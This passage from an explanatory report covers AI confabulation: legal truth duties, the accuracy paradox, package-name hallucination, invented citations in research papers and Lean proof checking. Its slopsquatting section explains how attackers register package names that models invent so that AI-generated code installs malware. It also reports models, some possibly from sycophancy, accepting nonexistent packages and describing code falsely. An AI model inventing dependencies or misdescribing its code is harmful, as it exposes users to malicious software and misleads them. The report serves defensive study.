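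Wachter and colleagues found few existing duties to tell the truth in EU law, and most apply only to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. They propose a new duty for developers to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to align their models with reliable sources through open, democratic processes, and make sure the sources are varied and representative. The closest precedent they found is a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

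A common objection is that the state shouldn't decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues partly answer it by asking for varied sources and public participation. Many confabulations, such as an invented book, involve no political dispute anyway.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody could enforce the duty where its proponents most want it. They acknowledge that the harms of careless speech are difficult to measure. A regulator could count invented references, but would struggle to prove that a summary of the causes of the First World War was illegally oversimplified. If it fined developers only for errors it could prove, they would concentrate on those, and the subtler problems would remain. The autocomplete ruling doesn't remove this difficulty, because it made Google responsible only after someone reported a specific violation.

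The duty could instead specify a process, such as testing for known kinds of error, publishing the results and correcting confirmed mistakes. This would be enforceable, but much more modest than a duty to tell the truth.

### Can more accuracy cause more harm?

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, think European regulators already pay too much attention to accuracy. They describe an "accuracy paradox" in which users see that an improving model is usually right, assume that each answer is right, and check less, so the remaining errors do more damage. They argue that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% would be a serious problem in law or medicine, because users couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

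They also argue that accuracy scores don't detect manipulation. For example, a chatbot could answer a question about sushi and add a link to a nutrition programme with the correct name and price. Nothing in the answer is false, but it may still steer the user for commercial reasons. This is a good argument against judging chatbots by accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that accuracy rules fail to make answers more accurate.

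The argument about trust is more directly relevant, and arithmetic shows when it holds. Suppose a model's errors fall from 90 to 10 per 1,000 answers, and users stop checking the answers as a result.

| User | Errors that get through before | Errors that get through after |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user who used to catch 20% of errors | 72 | 10 |
| Careful professional who used to catch 95% | 4.5 | 10 |

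The casual user is far better off despite checking nothing. The professional is worse off, because careful checking had been catching nearly all of the errors. In general, improvement can backfire in this way only if the new error rate is higher than the rate at which errors used to get through. The experiments on checking suggest that most ordinary users are much closer to the first row. Doctors and lawyers may be closer to the second, like the doctor in the model by De Chiara and colleagues. (The table also assumes that people ask the same number of questions. If they trust the model with more tasks, total harm could rise for casual users too.)

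Li and colleagues concede that improving accuracy can reduce hallucination. They want developers to keep improving it while adding other safeguards, including models that express uncertainty. An accuracy rule could encourage such models by penalising wrong answers more than abstentions. The paradox is therefore a better argument against scoring only correct answers, and against removing human checks too early, than against accuracy duties in general.

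### One minimum standard or competing regulators

A fixed standard could require, for example, that no more than 1% of the claims in a patient summary lack support in the record. Every hospital would benefit, including those that don't understand error rates, and developers couldn't choose an easier test. But a fixed number goes out of date. Artificial Analysis replaced its AA-Omniscience questions after less than a year, partly because some had become too easy, while Article 15 will first apply more than three years after the EU adopted the AI Act. A fixed standard also gives developers no reason to improve once they meet it.

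*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes an alternative in which the government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy a regulator's services but could choose which one. For patient summaries, one regulator might inspect random samples every week, while another might require software that links each claim to a source. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

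The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Europe has had trouble with a related system for medical devices, in which manufacturers choose and pay private certifiers, although the certifiers all apply the same rules. One certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was later found to be filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

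Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators, so the government has to measure outcomes well. Suppose one regulator's clients make serious errors in 1 of every 1,000 summaries and another's make them in 2 of every 1,000. The government would need to check about 23,500 summaries from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could check that many, but a single hospital probably couldn't. If the government counted only reported injuries, it would miss most errors, and a lenient regulator could look as good as a strict one.

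A fixed minimum standard therefore seems better for faults that are easy to define and check, such as citing a source that doesn't exist. Competing regulators would be more useful where the right test keeps changing, provided the government regularly checks a random sample of output itself.

### No measured fall in errors so far

None of these duties has yet produced a measured fall in confabulation. Article 15 doesn't apply until December 2027, and noyb's complaints have not led to an order against OpenAI. The Italian cases produced clearer warnings, which may have reduced harm slightly, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect.

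DeepSeek's promise is the best opportunity to look for an effect. Researchers could compare its models from before and after December 2025, when the commitments became binding. They would ask each model the same questions in Italian, without a warning about wrong answers. They would also need to test models from developers that made no such promise, because models improved across the industry during 2026. If DeepSeek's error rate fell no faster than the others', the promise probably made little difference.

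## Software packages, references and proofs: output a machine can check

Courts and regulators usually deal with a false answer months after someone has relied on it. A program can check within seconds whether a package or book exists, or whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, and block the output if it fails. Nobody has to notice the error or prove a loss. But a check catches only the kind of error it tests for, and it prevents harm only if it runs before anyone uses the output.

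### Invented package names

Programmers usually install packages of code that other people have published on public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code often name packages to install, and some of those packages don't exist.

The usual baseline is a study by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, who had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 generate 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

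In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. About half of the nearly 40,000 prompts came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask questions, and language models wrote the rest.

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Share of answers naming an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
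| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate in one column and the best in the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did about as well as the others, so the old gap between open and commercial models has closed at this level. But the best of the five was no better than GPT-4 Turbo in the original study (3.59%). All five models now have more capable successors, and Churilov didn't test coding agents that can search a registry as they work.

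These figures correct those Churilov published in May, which ranged from 4.6% to 6.1%. In November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and found that some of the "invented" names belonged to correct code. For example, Python programmers install a package called "opencv-python" but write "import cv2", so a program that looks up "cv2" may wrongly report a hallucination. Corrections like this lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The 2024 baseline hasn't had the same correction, so the comparison probably favors the newer models.

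*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes another measurement error. Some evaluations count modules that come with a programming language as invented because no registry lists them. In the paper's tests of small models, this inflated the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for the same error and found none, but even an automated check of whether a package exists needs a careful definition of what counts.

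### How an invented name becomes an attack

An invented package name is usually harmless, because the installation fails and the programmer looks for another package. But if an attacker has already published malicious code under that name, a programmer who trusts the model's suggestion will install and run it. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

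All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 package names. (The May version had reported 127.) An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models at once.

So far, few people seem to have registered such names. Of the 2,282 different names that the five models invented, 25 had become real packages about six months later. At least one contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to programmers who happened to choose the same name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

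Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public from the end of April until November, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Someone registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each. Publication had no visible effect, although the groups were too small to reveal a modest one.

### Lookups, approved lists and reserved names

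The simplest defence is to look up every package name before installing it. This catches names that nobody has registered, but those would have failed to install anyway, so the lookup mostly saves time. Raj and Sahu (2026) point out in *Names Can Hurt* that a malicious package passes this check because it exists.

Raj and Sahu therefore added a second check, which looks for signs of a neglected or fake package, such as having no listed maintainers. Of the 179 names their system flagged, 90 were already on PyPI, which they consider their most surprising result. Many of the flags were probably false alarms, though, because 36 of those 90 were for "pil", the name correct Python code uses to import Pillow, a widely used image library.

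An approved list is stricter. An organisation lets its programmers and AI agents install only packages that someone has reviewed, which blocks both names that don't exist and names that an attacker has just registered. But someone has to review the packages, and programmers have to wait when they need a new one. A bank can probably manage this more easily than a hobbyist.

Registries can also reserve names, which protects people who run no checks of their own. PyPI bans some names, and npm lets only an organisation publish under that organisation's prefix. When Churilov reported the original list of shared names, PyPI's security team found that outsiders could register 41 of the more than 100 Python names under its rules. Socket, a security company, found that 12 of the 18 JavaScript names were open. Reserving the remaining names would take little effort, but it would cover only invented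 names that somebody had already found.

Giving the model registry information before it answers is less dependable than any of these blocks. Djire and colleagues tried this with eight small open models in four programming languages, and it reduced the rate of invented packages in 18 of the 32 combinations. A model can fail to use this information, but an installer that accepts only approved packages will reject an invented name whatever the model writes.

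### Larger models still accept plausible names

Better models might eventually make these checks unnecessary. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested this in *Refusing the Impossible* with 270 impossible programming requests, to which the right response was to point out the problem. Some asked for something known to be mathematically impossible, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others asked for a package or feature that sounded real but didn't exist.

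Dasu and colleagues gave the requests to 17 open models. The table shows how often models of different sizes hallucinated, usually by writing code as if the request made sense. Size is the number of weights in the model.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible names that don't exist | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
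| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepted all 22 invented JavaScript and Rust packages. For one invented package, it gave an installation command, several usage examples and a security tip.

This pattern fits the account of guessing from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. A theoretical limit is a general principle that a model can learn from textbooks and apply to new requests. But a model can't tell from a well-formed package name whether anyone has published it, just as it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. The models did much better when the name looked wrong, accepting misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time.

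These rates are far higher than Churilov's because the users in this test supplied the false name themselves, so some of the errors may be sycophancy. The test also included no closed models, and the smaller models ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse. One large model, MiniMax-M3, accepted only 31% of the plausible names, so the weakness isn't universal. But it reached its output limit before answering 28 of the 361 prompts, including eight that had a solution.

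A lookup would catch only some of these failures. In 47% of the hallucinations, the code used something that didn't exist and would have failed before running. In another 43%, the code used only real components and could run, but a comment or explanation made a false claim about it. For example, a program that estimates the number of different items in a stream could run perfectly but be described as giving an exact count. Checking package names wouldn't reveal this error, but testing the program on a long stream might.

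### Invented references in research papers

References in research papers are also easy to look up, and invented ones have become more common. An audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

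Computer science papers also contain invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that these rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026 at SIGCSE TS, a conference on teaching computing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference.

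Moderators and journals catch few of these fakes. Yin's audit of scientific papers also estimates that 78.8% of non-existent citations got past the moderators at arXiv, the site where many scientists post papers before peer review. When papers from bioRxiv, a similar site for biology, were published in journals, 85.3% of the references that matched no known work were still there.

Automatic checks can also flag real references and miss invented ones. The study behind the SIGCSE figures started with 464 suspicious references and, after cautious checking by hand, confirmed only 30 as invented. A conference that rejected papers on suspicion alone could therefore punish many innocent authors. An earlier version of the audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) extracted no citations from 16 of its 50 papers, and so missed nine of the 13 invented references.

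Looking up a reference also becomes less reliable as fakes accumulate. Google Scholar builds some of its entries from the reference lists of other papers, so an invented work can get an entry once someone has cited it. Yin found a growing number of such entries. Registering an invented package name has a similar effect, but someone has to do that deliberately.

Even a perfect lookup would show only that a cited work exists. Yin thinks citations to real works that don't support the claim are more common and harder to detect. As with court filings, finding these errors requires reading the source. A language model can do this instead of a person, but it makes mistakes too.

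### What conferences and arXiv do to authors

Conferences have begun to reject papers without a full review if they contain invented references. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) did this to submissions in which reviewers had found citations to non-existent works. Its final checks for the 2026 conference then found such citations in more than 100 accepted papers. ICLR, a machine learning conference, rejects papers for extensive, undisclosed use of language models. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR hired GPTZero to check future submissions for fabricated citations.

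In May 2026, arXiv announced a harsher penalty under which authors can lose the right to post for a year after a single offence. The announcement, quoted in FlowingData (2026), bases the penalty on an existing rule that each author on a paper "takes full responsibility for all its contents", however they were produced.

To impose the ban, arXiv needs "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a model's output. CERN Courier (2026) gives as examples an invented reference and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Software and readers' complaints identify suspect papers. According to TechSpot, moderators must then verify the evidence, and authors can appeal before the ban becomes final. Some authors who want to return after the year will have to submit already peer-reviewed work, typically three times.

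A year's ban from arXiv should deter researchers more than a $3,000 fine deters a lawyer, at least in fields where nearly everyone posts there. Checking 30 references takes perhaps an hour, which is little work to avoid a ban. But the deterrent effect depends on the chance of getting caught, and research integrity experts said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that policing the rule at scale may be impossible. Yin's arXiv data end in August 2025, so they can't show whether the ban has worked.

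The site could run the lookup when authors upload a paper and list the references it couldn't find. The authors could then correct them or explain that a source is obscure. Careless authors would fix most of their errors without being punished, and the penalty could fall mainly on people who ignored the list.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already accepted.

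To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model can write the numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. If the model wrote 2(m + n + 1) instead, the two sides would differ by 2. Lean could not prove them equal, so it would reject the proof, however convincing the accompanying explanation was.

Lean also rejects a proof that relies on an invented theorem, because the theorem isn't in its library. If the theorem is real but doesn't justify the step, the proof still fails. Looking up a reference doesn't check whether a real paper supports the claim it's cited for.

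The same check works for proofs that few people could verify themselves. The usual school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ operations. Suppose a model writes a Lean proof that a better method takes only about n^(9/4) operations for large n. The kernel can check every step, even if the proof runs to hundreds of pages.

A model that searches for proofs can be wrong most of the time without doing any harm, because Lean can discard the false proofs before anyone believes them. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of being valid, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof. The false proofs still use computing time.

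### Whether the theorem says what people meant

Lean can't tell whether the formal statement expresses the question that mathematicians wanted to answer. A small change in wording can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. In the imagined matrix proof, the claim is roughly this, where k is any exponent above 9/4:

There is a number C such that, for every n, C × nᵏ operations are enough.

The same C has to work for tables of every size. Now suppose someone accidentally reversed the order:

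For every n, there is a number C such that C × nᵏ operations are enough.

This second statement is true for any exponent, even k = 1, because C can be different for each n. For tables with 1,000 rows, a C of a few million would be enough. Lean would correctly accept a proof of the statement, but the result would put no limit on how fast the work grows.

Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it. They should also check which axioms the proof uses, because Lean lets an author assume extra ones or leave a gap with a placeholder, although it will report both. This is far less work than checking a long proof line by line. They still have to be careful about what they conclude from the proof. For example, a valid proof of the matrix claim wouldn't by itself make any computer faster, because C could be so large that the method helped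 only with tables too big to store.

### When the check has to run

The faster an output can do damage, the earlier a check has to run. A malicious package can do damage as soon as a program runs it, so looking it up the next day helps only with the clean-up. If an AI agent installs packages without asking anyone, no person has a chance to notice a strange name first. The installer should therefore run the check, so that the agent can't skip it.

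There is more time to check references. ACL found its invented citations during final checks on accepted papers, when it could still act on them. GPTZero found 100 invented citations in more than 51 papers from NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, but only after reviewers had accepted the papers. Correcting a published paper still helps its later readers, but it doesn't remove the invented reference from other papers that have copied it.

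Most confabulations can't be checked against a registry, because no database lists every true statement about a patient or a period of history. Developers can make part of an answer on such subjects checkable by requiring the model to quote an exact passage from a source for each claim. A program can confirm that the passage appears in the source and withhold any claim whose passage doesn't. A person then only has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, which is quicker than searching a whole medical record. NYU Langone similarly links each fact to a clinical note, but the check depends on a doctor clicking the link.
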